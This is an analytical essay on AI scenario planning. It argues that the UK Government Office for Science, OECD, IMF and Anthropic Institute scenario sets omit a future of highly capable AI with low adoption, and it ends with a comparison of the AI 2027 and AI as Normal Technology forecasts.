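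The Office has reasons for linking the two. More reliable systems have more uses, and people trust them more. In its high-adoption scenarios, the Office also assumes that AI becomes much cheaper than hiring a person for the same job, so firms that adopt it outcompete firms that don't. This is plausible in the long run but a lot to expect by 2030. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, AI reaches its high level only from 2029 onwards, which leaves firms a year or so to reorganise around it. They will have been using earlier systems for some time by then, so it's possible, but only around one in four firms used AI in 2026, according to figures the Office cites.

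### Reading an adoption survey

Near the end of 2029, a planner in a government department might have a new survey showing that a sizeable minority of businesses have built AI into their work, and that most of those control it tightly. She would rate this a 2 or a 3 on the Office's scale, look for similar scenarios, and find Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slowed after 2028. The causes in Slow Burn were shortages of computing power and specialised data, and the limits of current designs. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupted the supply of chips. In both scenarios, AI still occasionally needs a person to step in, and skilled people are better at strategy and open-ended work. The planner now believes all this about AI systems, although her survey was only about firms.

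Suppose she starts by giving each scenario a probability of 20%. Suppose also that an adoption reading of 3 or below turns up 90% of the time in scenarios that score 3 or below, and 10% of the time in the others. These figures are invented, because the Office gives none. Her one survey raises the probability of capability 1 from 40% to about 86%.

She could check capability directly by looking at the results of AI tests, as a sensible planner would before deciding that progress had stalled. Suppose the tests put capability at 3 or above and are as reliable as the survey. Each of the five scenarios then matches one of the two results but not the other, so each gives the pair a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of each scenario therefore returns to exactly 20%.

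She would probably conclude that her evidence was mixed and that she should wait for more. But the two readings conflict only because her list has no scenario with high capability and low adoption. Under that sixth scenario, the probability of seeing both readings would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, nine times the probability under any of the other five. If she had started with the sixth scenario at 10% and the others at 18% each, the sixth would now be at 50%.

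As with futures A and B, more surveys would not help her. With three independent adoption readings and one capability test, the shorter list would still give capability 1 a probability of about 98%. If she had only the capability test, she would make the reverse mistake. Every scenario with capability of 3 or more has adoption of at least 4, so she would expect at least half of all businesses to be using AI, and might plan for a labour market upheaval that would not happen by 2030.

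### What the revision removed

The 2023 set had little or none of this problem. The web edition of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) includes the old scores, and an annex to the 2026 report matches each old scenario with its nearest successor.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | Nearest 2026 scenario | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | None (merged into Take-Off) | | |
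| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
| None | | | Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 |

Three of the five old scenarios had capability of 3 or more and use of 3 or less. The revision left none.

The annex gives a reason for each change. The Office raised adoption in the workforce scenario from 3 to 5 because so many firms would have to adopt AI before it displaced workers on a large scale. It lowered capability in the "Wild West" scenario from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would show a slowdown. And it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge scenario because the two overlapped. (The annex isn't a complete record. It leaves out the workforce scenario's fall in capability from 4 to 3, for example,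 and Knife's Edge's fall in use from 5 to 4.)

Each reason is fairly sensible on its own, but none of them is about capable AI with limited use becoming less likely. The merger is the clearest case. The two scenarios did overlap, since both scored 5 on capability and involved AI systems that might not act as intended. But one scored 2 on use and the other 5, and the merger lost that difference.

The change to the workforce scenario is also not clearly justified, because elsewhere in the 2026 report the Government Office for Science notes that even uneven adoption of AI could displace a significant number of workers. The old scenario described roughly this outcome, with automation hitting some sectors hard and sparing others.

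The revision seems to have tied capability and adoption more closely together. The correlation between the two scores rises from about 0.49 to about 0.67, but with five hand-picked scenarios that means almost nothing as a statistic. The effect of a low reading on a planner's beliefs is more informative. With the same invented likelihoods and equal priors, a reading of 3 or below would have lowered the probability of capability 3 or more from 80% to 76% on the old list. On the new list, the same reading lowers it from 60% to 14%.

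The 2023 and 2026 scores aren't on the same scale, because the Office defines each score relative to the time of writing and to what seemed plausible for 2030. A 3 for use in 2023 therefore doesn't mean the same as a 3 for adoption in 2026. The order of the scenarios within each set can still be compared, and it supports the same conclusion. In 2023, one of the two scenarios with the highest capability shared the lowest score for use. In 2026, the two scenarios with the lowest capability have the two lowest adoption scores.

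The supporting analysis changed in the same direction. In 2023 the experts said high use went most naturally with tight corporate control of AI, safe systems and global cooperation. The 2026 version adds capability to that list, on the grounds that people and organisations are likely to use more capable systems more. The 2023 lists were presented as only a few key examples, so the experts may have seen the connection without recording it. But they apparently didn't think it was strong enough to rule out the opposite combination.

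Unpredictable Advanced AI shows what that combination might look like. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, surprising almost everyone. Start-ups and highly skilled people adopt the agents at once, but large, cautious organisations don't, and the public is nervous. A few users cause most of the effects, which include new vaccines, attacks on public services and terrorist work on biological weapons. This scenario is close to C, the omitted future in the invented example of A, B and C. A planner with the 2023 set could have found it on her list.

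However, it covers only one version of that future, in which use is low because the agents are new. Neither set describes a world where strong systems have been on sale for years and firms still haven't reorganised around them. A department would face different problems in that world.

### Separating jobs from adoption

One change in 2026 did make the set better at telling futures apart. In 2023, the factor for AI use also covered AI's effect on jobs, so a single score had to reflect both how many firms used AI and how many people had lost work because of it. After feedback from peer reviewers, the Office made labour displacement a separate factor to avoid conflating the two.

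Augmented Growth and Take-Off show the benefit of scoring jobs and adoption separately. Both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Take-Off scores 5. In Augmented Growth, firms mostly use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels. If jobs and adoption still shared a score, a planner might take stable employment as a sign that firms weren't using AI much, even though around half of them were.

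Adoption covers consumers, businesses, public opinion, effects on society and how much freedom people give AI to act. Slow Burn scores 1 on adoption even though people use AI widely, because they restrict what it may do. A survey that only counts firms with an AI subscription could therefore show high adoption in a world that the Office would score at 1.

Having separate factors doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them to describe a missing future. Capability and adoption have been separate factors since 2023, but none of the 2026 scenarios combines high capability with low adoption.

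### What the Office tells its readers

The Office acknowledges this gap in its list of limitations. The scenarios generally assume that higher capability drives higher adoption, but the Office says "it is possible that higher capability coexists with lower adoption". It lists restricted access and organisational, legal, regulatory and cultural barriers as possible causes, and adds that fewer workers might lose their jobs as a result. Other parts of government are working on some of these uncertainties.

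The Government Office for Science declines to say how likely any scenario is and doesn't claim that the set is exhaustive. It says that the real future will contain elements of all five. It never asserts that low adoption means low capability, so a planner who draws that conclusion is going beyond what it wrote.

A reader could build the missing scenario from the parts provided. The Office sets out its three capability trajectories in a separate annex and suggests using them on their own. The barriers to adoption in Slow Burn are social acceptance, reliability, legal liability and organisations' ability to adapt. Only reliability depends directly on how good the systems are, so the other three could also hold back adoption at capability 3.

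But the Office also lists early warning among the purposes of the scenarios, and tells readers to ask "How would we know whether we're moving towards one or other of these futures?" and what they would need to measure to find out. This use can mislead people, and it is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that the real future will be a mixture. If the elements can mix freely, an adoption survey provides evidence about adoption but little about capability. It is evidence of movement towards "one or other of these futures" only if the elements of each future occur together.

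The advice would be safe if readers tracked the six factors separately and then checked whether the combination resembled any of the scenarios. The Office doesn't tell them to do this, and its warning about capability and adoption comes about 20 pages earlier. The students with the pruned car diagram had a warning on the same page, and it barely helped. The Office's warning may work better because it is more specific, but it is only a few sentences long, and readers also see five full narratives.

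The remedy would be cheap: a sixth scenario, or a sentence beside the monitoring question.

A case study in the 2026 report shows how organisations that use the scenarios can inherit the gap. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, reasoning that its main question was how the health system would deploy and govern the technology and capture value from it. It then selected the three scenarios with capability scores of 3 or more, which were Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, with adoption scores of 4, 5 and 4 respectively.

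The department did treat adoption as uncertain, and it asked clinicians, regulators and others whether its versions of the scenarios were credible and complete. Some of them may well have mentioned hospitals that buy good AI but hardly use it. But none of the three scenarios it started from has low adoption. If hospitals are still using little AI in 2029, planners with those three scenarios could easily conclude that adoption is just late, and keep preparing for a transformation without knowing when it will come.

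## Scenario sets built on a single scale

The Government Office for Science scored capability and adoption separately, so readers could see which combinations were missing. Three other scenario sets from 2026 each arrange their futures along one scale. The OECD, a policy research organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, varies how fast capability advances. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) varies how fast AI spreads. Economists at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, vary the overall size of AI's effect on the US economy.

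Planners can easily check a single scale for gaps, but a scenario set that covers the whole scale can still omit capability without uptake, a future in which AI keeps improving but economic use or measured output doesn't follow.

### The OECD: four rates of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four classes of scenario for the OECD.

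| Class | What leading AI systems can do in 2030 | What they still need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, with reliability problems | Detailed prompts, context and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clear instructions, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | General directions and limits |
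| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks in general, as well as people or better | Little, though they collaborate with people where necessary |

They scored each class on nine capability indicators, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. The indicators run from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level, and the leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Hobbs and colleagues gave the classes no probabilities, because they thought the evidence up to October 2025 couldn't rule any of them out. (A complete stall from that date already looks less plausible. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* mentions a step change in AI coding in December 2025 and apparent further gains with Anthropic's Mythos model.)

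This list covers nearly every possible rate of progress. Progress either stops or continues at some speed, which leaves only AI getting worse for a catch-all hypothesis. A world where AI becomes more capable but few people use it falls under "progress continues" rather than the catch-all, and so does a world where every office uses the same systems all day.

Strong test results and a weak adoption survey, which contradicted each other under every scenario in the UK set, don't conflict here because the OECD classes include no prediction about adoption. A planner who wants to learn something from an adoption survey has to supply that prediction herself, and her conclusion depends on the uptake she assumes within each class.

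Suppose she gives "progress continues" and "progress slows" a 50% chance each, and uses the likelihoods from the invented example of A, B and C. Surveys show low uptake 80% of the time if progress slows or if uptake lags behind capability, and 20% of the time if progress continues and uptake follows capability. After three low readings, she is about 98% sure that progress has slowed if she assumes that uptake always follows capability, but about 66% sure if she thinks uptake is equally likely to follow or to lag. The four-class list and the surveys are the same in both cases, so nobody reading the list could tell which assumption she had made.

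Hobbs and colleagues tried to get beyond a single scale by adding eight variants, two for each class. These include "Forgetful AI", which has trouble with memory, and "Digital Only AI", which does much better on a computer than in a robot. But all eight vary what AI can do. Even "Socially-Limited AI", whose name suggests a world that has turned against the technology, is a set of capability scores.

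The paper does discuss the use of AI, but mainly as a cause of progress. Developers need money for larger training runs, and the cost of the computing power used to train leading models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. If customers see few benefits, investors may pull back and progress may slow. This is probably the best argument for leaving a scenario of capability without uptake off a list, since it implies that progress would soon stall in such a future.

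The argument seems much stronger for 2040 than for 2030, because investors can fund a technology on expectations for years. A small number of heavy users might also pay enough to keep development going. Hobbs and colleagues call both the direction and the size of these influences uncertain. In their stalled future, firms keep adopting existing AI and building applications with it after capability has stopped improving, so a planner who sees rising adoption can't safely conclude that capability is rising either.

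### The IMF: two speeds of diffusion

The IMF's set has the opposite strength. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop that the IMF held in December 2025 with a research group at the University of Virginia. Around 50 people took part in its scenario exercise, which compared two futures over five years:

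- **Baseline diffusion.** AI spreads gradually and unevenly, because of regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and a shortage of skills.
- **Runaway diffusion.** AI spreads quickly and widely, automates work across the economy and displaces many workers.

In both scenarios, AI becomes able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. The organisers chose this assumption in advance, and the IMF (2025) told participants in its agenda that the exercise would assume transformative AI and explore different "diffusion paths". Barhoumi and colleagues explain that this let people set aside doubts about the technology and concentrate on adoption, which is sensible when a group has two sessions.

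The IMF's baseline scenario is a version of diffusion-limited progress, a future in which slow adoption by organisations limits the pace of AI's effects. The IMF therefore has a scenario for capable AI with slow uptake, which the 2026 UK set lacks, but none for AI that isn't very capable.

Suppose a survey in 2029 shows that few firms use AI, and the actual reason is that it still makes too many mistakes. A planner with the IMF's list will recognise the baseline scenario and conclude that red tape, fear and poor training are holding back an excellent technology. She may spend money on skills and helping firms adopt AI. Some of that might be useful anyway, but it wouldn't make the AI reliable. A planner with the OECD's list would be more likely to take the survey as a sign that progress had slowed. She would be right in this case, but wrong if the AI were good and firms were reluctant to use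 it.

Speakers on the workshop's first day considered capability paths from a stall to rapid acceleration, and Barhoumi and colleagues report that policymakers can't assume any single "baseline" future. Yet one of the only two scenarios is called "baseline." Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, made a similar point when he presented the scenarios in April 2026, warning governments against locking policy into one view of how fast AI will spread or how capable it will be, as News Ghana reported. The two scenarios help governments plan for different speeds of adoption, but not for different levels of capability.

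Participants didn't think that firms would automatically adopt AI as it got better or cheaper. The price of running some leading models had fallen by more than 99%, yet they thought uncertain rules, compliance costs, organisational inertia and lack of trust were still holding back adoption. They expected AI to raise productivity in both scenarios, with larger gains under runaway diffusion. The IMF set therefore also lacks a future in which firms adopt AI widely but become little more productive.

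### The Anthropic Institute: three sizes of effect

The third set comes with a full economic model. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat the economy as a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, each of which people perform many times. Three quantities determine how much AI raises productivity:

- *m*, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. This represents capability.
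- *d*, the diffusion share. Out of all the times people perform those tasks, it is the fraction in which they actually use AI.
- *a*, the productivity gain each time someone uses AI, measured in logarithms.

To a first approximation, the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, is

change in ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. The diffusion share, *d*, is the term that turns what AI can do into what people use it for. If *d* is zero, AI has no effect on productivity however large *m* is.

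These are the three scenarios' values for the start of 2030. "Cognitive" workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of US employment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
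| Productivity gain per use | about 35% | about 57% | about 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues allow for people using AI for less than it can do. In the substantial scenario, as described in Anthropic's plain-language guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most of that work without it. However, *m* and *d* rise together across the scenarios. Three values of each could make nine combinations, but the set contains only the three in which both are low, both are middling or both are high.

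Three other settings also become more disruptive from one scenario to the next: AI replaces workers more often instead of helping them, fewer new tasks appear for people, and displaced workers find it harder to change occupation. Only the speed at which expanding industries advertise jobs works the other way. It rises in the more extreme scenarios, so those industries can take on displaced workers sooner. The set is still close to a single scale, because the other six settings (*m*, *d*, *a* and the three listed above) all move together towards a larger effect.

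### Holding use low

The model can still show what happens if capability rises and use doesn't. Korinek and colleagues put the diffusion share in mid-2026 at 10%. If it stays there while capability rises to 0.5, its value in the extreme scenario, AI does 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% of all work in 2030, barely more than in the modest scenario.

The effect on GDP depends on the other settings. The last two rows below are rough calculations from the model's equations, and they leave out the extra unemployment that would lower GDP a little.

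| 2030 | *m* | *d* | Work done with AI | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | +32.4% |
| Extreme capability, today's *d*, other settings modest | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5% | about +2% |
| Extreme capability, today's *d*, other settings extreme | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5% | about +5 to 6% |

A planner who saw GDP 2% or 5% above its old path would place the economy between the modest and substantial scenarios. If she then inferred AI capability from that placement, she would estimate it at between 0.2 and 0.3, when the true value is 0.5.

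Better economic statistics wouldn't help her. In this model *m* and *d* always appear multiplied together, so she can't use GDP, wages or unemployment to tell very capable AI that people rarely use from weaker AI that they use often. With *m* at 0.5, *d* at 0.08 and everything else as in the modest scenario, AI would do 4% of work, the same as in the modest scenario.

That last case also shows why rising adoption doesn't rule out capability without uptake. By Korinek and colleagues' estimates, AI does about 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. A rise to 4% would nearly triple the use of AI, and the news would report many firms adopting it. Yet *d* would have fallen from 10% to 8%, because what AI could do would have grown faster than its use.

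The two economies would look alike in 2030 but could diverge quickly afterwards. If the barriers to adoption then disappeared and *d* rose to 0.6, AI would do 12% of all work in the economy with *m* at 0.2, as in the substantial scenario. In the economy with *m* at 0.5, it would do 30%, as in the extreme scenario, without any further invention. A government that had classified its economy as "modest" would be badly prepared for this.

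In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that AI which "can do amazing things but nobody uses it" won't have an economic impact. The online version of the model lets anyone set capability and adoption separately. Korinek and colleagues also describe one mixed case, with substantial capability and use but extreme disruption and scarce capital, in which GDP rises by 7.2% while workers' total income falls. So the model can represent the future that the list of three scenarios leaves out.

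Unfortunately, people are much more likely to remember the list, and parts of the paper encourage them to treat it as a set of rival hypotheses. Korinek and colleagues note that AI has had little visible effect on the labour market so far, and suggest that we are either in the modest scenario or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. A third possibility, beyond the two they offer, is that AI is becoming very capable and will remain little used for years. They also write that data on their parameters "will tell us which scenario we are in". This is fine if a planner measures *m* and *d* separately and is willing to find a combination that isn't on the list, but if she looks for the nearest of the three scenarios, she can make the mistake described above.

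### A capability measure built from use

Measuring *m* separately is difficult. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues take it from a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The study scores each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work. Use that only assists a worker counts at half weight, and tasks with very little use count as zero. The average across all occupations is 0.14.

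That is a reasonable, cautious estimate of where AI matters today, but as a measure of capability it would partly miss what AI can do but isn't yet used for. A task that AI could do perfectly would add nothing to the estimate if nobody asked AI to do it.

O'Reilly cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US working hours, around four times the model's value of *m*. The two figures measure different things, and what is possible in theory may be well above what is practical. But suppose *m* is 0.57 today. Since AI does about 1.4% of all work, *d* would be about 2.5% instead of 10%. The model's account of the present economy would stay the same, but there would be far more unused capability.

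When Korinek and colleagues choose values of *m* for 2030, they switch to ratings of what AI could feasibly do. A planner who tracks the 2026 measure to see which of those values it is approaching would therefore be comparing a measure of use with a forecast of feasibility. She could conclude that capability was behind schedule when only use was.

### What the data from 2025 and 2026 can distinguish

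Snyder (2026) opens *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, a Wharton School article for business leaders, by remarking that recent signals about AI often point in very different directions. A planner would expect this if her scenarios left out a possible future, but she might also see it because the technology was new and the data were poor.

The signals about AI use are clearer than most. According to the Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues draw on, 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. Answers to a separate question showed that workers in 23% of firms used generative AI for their own tasks.

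These shares overstate how much work AI does. A law firm that uses AI to summarise some documents counts as an AI-using firm, just like one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. Korinek and colleagues therefore chose 10% for *d*, using judgement because no survey counts individual tasks.

The productivity statistics are quieter still. In Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026), the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, says that macroeconomic data don't yet reflect AI adoption. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that AI doesn't help much, or that the modest scenario is coming true. The model's own numbers show why it is weak evidence for either. With 1.4% of work done with AI and a gain per use between 0.30 and 0.45, productivity should so far have risen by

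0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25% to 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45 ≈ 0.4%

in total, spread over more than a year. Productivity grows by about 1% a year without AI and bounces around for many other reasons, so an effect this small would be very hard to see even if every use of AI were a success.

All three Anthropic scenarios also start from the same capability and use in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. A quiet 2026 is about equally likely under each of them, and under the missing scenario of capability without uptake. By Bayes' rule, it should hardly change the planner's beliefs about which scenario she is in. She can say that capability has risen and use is still shallow, but that fits the early years of nearly any scenario, including the missing one.

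### Slow uptake and uptake without output

Capability without uptake covers two situations that call for different responses. Firms may not use capable AI much (a low *d* in the model), or they may use it a great deal with hardly any change in measured output (a low *a*).

The second can hide capability just as effectively. Suppose AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it 60% of the time, as in the extreme scenario, but always as an aid that makes them only 5% more productive. Under the model's first-order equations, GDP would be about 1.4% higher than without AI, a slightly smaller gain than in the modest scenario.

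The table compares what a planner might expect to see in each case with what they might see in a real stall in capability. The entries are rough expectations, not measurements.

| | Capability stalls | Slow uptake | Uptake without output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of AI tests | Flat | Rising | Rising |
| Share of work done with AI | Low, or rising as firms catch up | Low | High |
| AI developers' revenue | Can still grow | Grows, perhaps from a few heavy users | Grows quickly |
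| National productivity | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Many people care most about productivity, but it is the only row that has the same entry in all three columns. Developers' revenue is more informative, but it is easy to misread. Fast revenue growth is evidence against the idea that nobody wants AI, but it doesn't show how many firms are paying or whether they produce more as a result. A company that buys AI for all its staff and gains nothing adds as much to the developer's revenue as one that buys the same amount and doubles its output.

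The best evidence on whether using AI increases output comes from trials, much of it from trials with programmers. Hobbs and colleagues describe randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, where programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. Another trial found a 30% improvement in completion time with no loss of quality. But in a third study, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

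That last result is a small-scale case of uptake without output. Everyone in the AI group had the tool, and if surveyed, they would have been wrong about whether it helped. The result doesn't show that the same is true of programmers in general, since the other trials point the other way, and all the trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier. AI has also spread unusually far in programming. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python code by US programmers in December 2024, so a gap between use and output may appear there years before it could elsewhere.

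There are other signs that productivity gains are smaller across the economy than on individual tasks. One estimate based on conversations with Claude found that AI would make people about five times as productive per task, a gain of 1.6 in logarithms. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios at about a quarter of that logarithmic gain, or 35% to 57%, because trials and experience at leading firms suggest much smaller gains. A conversation can show that AI drafted a contract in a minute, but somebody still has to check it, discuss it with the client and wait for a signature.

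Bottlenecks of this sort limit the whole economy too. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks mostly complement one another, so doing one much faster is of limited use if the rest take as long as before. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, at 0.5. In a simplified economy with that elasticity and only one kind of input, making 5% of all work free would raise output by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.95²). Better AI would then raise output further only if it could also do some of the other 95%.

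Some benefits may also go unmeasured. A family that uses a free AI system to plan its meals and fill in its tax return may save several hours a month, but almost none of that benefit enters GDP. The Anthropic model leaves out household use for this reason.

The "Stalled Progress" scenario in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) comes close to combining these elements. AI advances steadily, but workers lack the skills to use it, adoption is uneven, productivity growth is patchy, and the gains go mainly to businesses and places with AI expertise. A planner who remembered only the name would probably group it with the OECD's "progress stalls", which is nearly the opposite claim about the technology.

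### Asking about capability and use separately

Forecasts can hide the distinction between AI's capability and its adoption as easily as scenarios do. If someone predicts 3% growth in 2030, nobody can tell from that number whether she expects weak AI or strong AI that firms ignore. Asking her how capable she thinks AI will be, and then how much of that capability people will use, would show which she expects.

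Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked which of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, AI would do as well as a skilled professional by 2030. They then asked how much of the work within AI's abilities people would actually use it for, so a respondent could predict very capable AI but little use of it.

| | Middle answer | Middle half of answers | Modest / substantial / extreme |
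|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (*m*) | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Use (*d*) | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 |

When Korinek and colleagues ran people's answers through the model, the median result for 2030 was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. They describe the public's expectations as close to the substantial scenario, which is true of GDP but hides differences in the answers behind it. The typical respondent expects AI to be considerably more capable than the scenario assumes and to be used just as much, but with less of that use replacing workers.

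A more extreme respondent would be even harder to spot. Someone at the 75th percentile on capability and the 25th on use would expect AI to do 0.59 × 0.22, or about 13%, of all work, almost the same as the substantial scenario's 12%. She expects something close to capability without uptake, but summarizing her views by their economic effect would group her with people who expect middling AI and moderate use.

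The published medians don't show how many such people there are, because they summarize the answers to each question separately. Only 3,259 respondents answered all five questions required for the model. They are members of the public, a quarter of whom think AI can already build and maintain a working software product, while 40% think it will never make a Nobel-level discovery, so their answers are weak evidence about 2030. But the survey design would work just as well with experts, and cross-tabulating their answers to the two questions would show how many of them take the missing combination seriously.

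## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

People who expected AI to transform the world used to argue about whether it would do so in a slow or a fast takeoff. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that people could check against economic statistics. On his version, a takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. (That would still be startling, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.)

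Bostrom defined takeoff speed by what machines can do and Christiano by what the economy produces, so their definitions agree only if output follows capability fairly closely. If AI outperforms every human expert by 2030 but most organisations need another 20 years to reorganise around it, the takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition, while the statistics Christiano had in mind might show nothing unusual for a decade. Whether people expected a fast or slow takeoff, they mostly assumed that capability would determine how quickly things changed and that the rest of the world would keep up.

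*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates disagreement about how fast AI capability rises from disagreement about how fast the economy changes. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. Rewording the question can move such dates by 10 to 15 years, which still leaves most of the 69-year gap.

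### Why diffusion might take decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for diffusion-limited progress. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities.

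*AI as Normal Technology* divides AI's progress from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn these into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure and limits on its speed, roughly as follows.

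| Stage | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Building products | Uplift studies, which measure how much a tool speeds people up | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are risky |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

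The main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years according to a summary of the paper. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but much more once they had redesigned the building and the work around electricity.

Other examples come from AI itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show the cars were safe in one setting before they tried a harder one. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Narayanan points out that projections still show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because anyone has found something radiologists do better than AI.

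These cases show that long delays happen, but they don't establish how long AI's will be. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technologies, and the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger argument, that slow diffusion holds back capability as well. They think AI has already learned much of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from being used. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, summarizes this as the claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

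A planner needs to distinguish the two arguments because they predict different test results. If slow diffusion only delays AI's effects, capability can advance quickly in the meantime. If it also deprives developers of the experience they need, capability should advance more slowly too.

### How AI 2027 reaches a takeoff

Two weeks before that essay appeared, a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. Its causal chain runs roughly like this:

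1. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. Few people use them as personal assistants, though they begin to change programming.
2. The leading AI company concentrates on systems that speed up its own research. By the end of 2026, its software research runs 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI.
3. In 2027, AI takes over coding completely and then the rest of AI research. Each generation helps build the next one faster, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
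4. Governments and armed forces adopt the new systems, which also help to remove the remaining obstacles to their use.

Hospitals and law firms could ignore AI until late 2027 without slowing this chain much. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, identifies AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so the usual barriers to adoption are weakest where the scenario depends on it.

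The reply also argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and the reply argues that AI took decades because it learned so little from each example. Future systems may learn more.

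The example of a teenager who quickly learns to drive is a good answer to the claim that AI must learn slowly, but a weaker one to the claim that people will be slow to trust AI. A regulator may want millions of miles of evidence however quickly the driver learned.

The two sides disagree most about the third step. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a company can get most of the way to superintelligence by automating its own research. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones, would follow the usual patterns of technology. He and Kapoor expect it to run into limits outside the laboratory that better software can't remove.

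### What would change their minds

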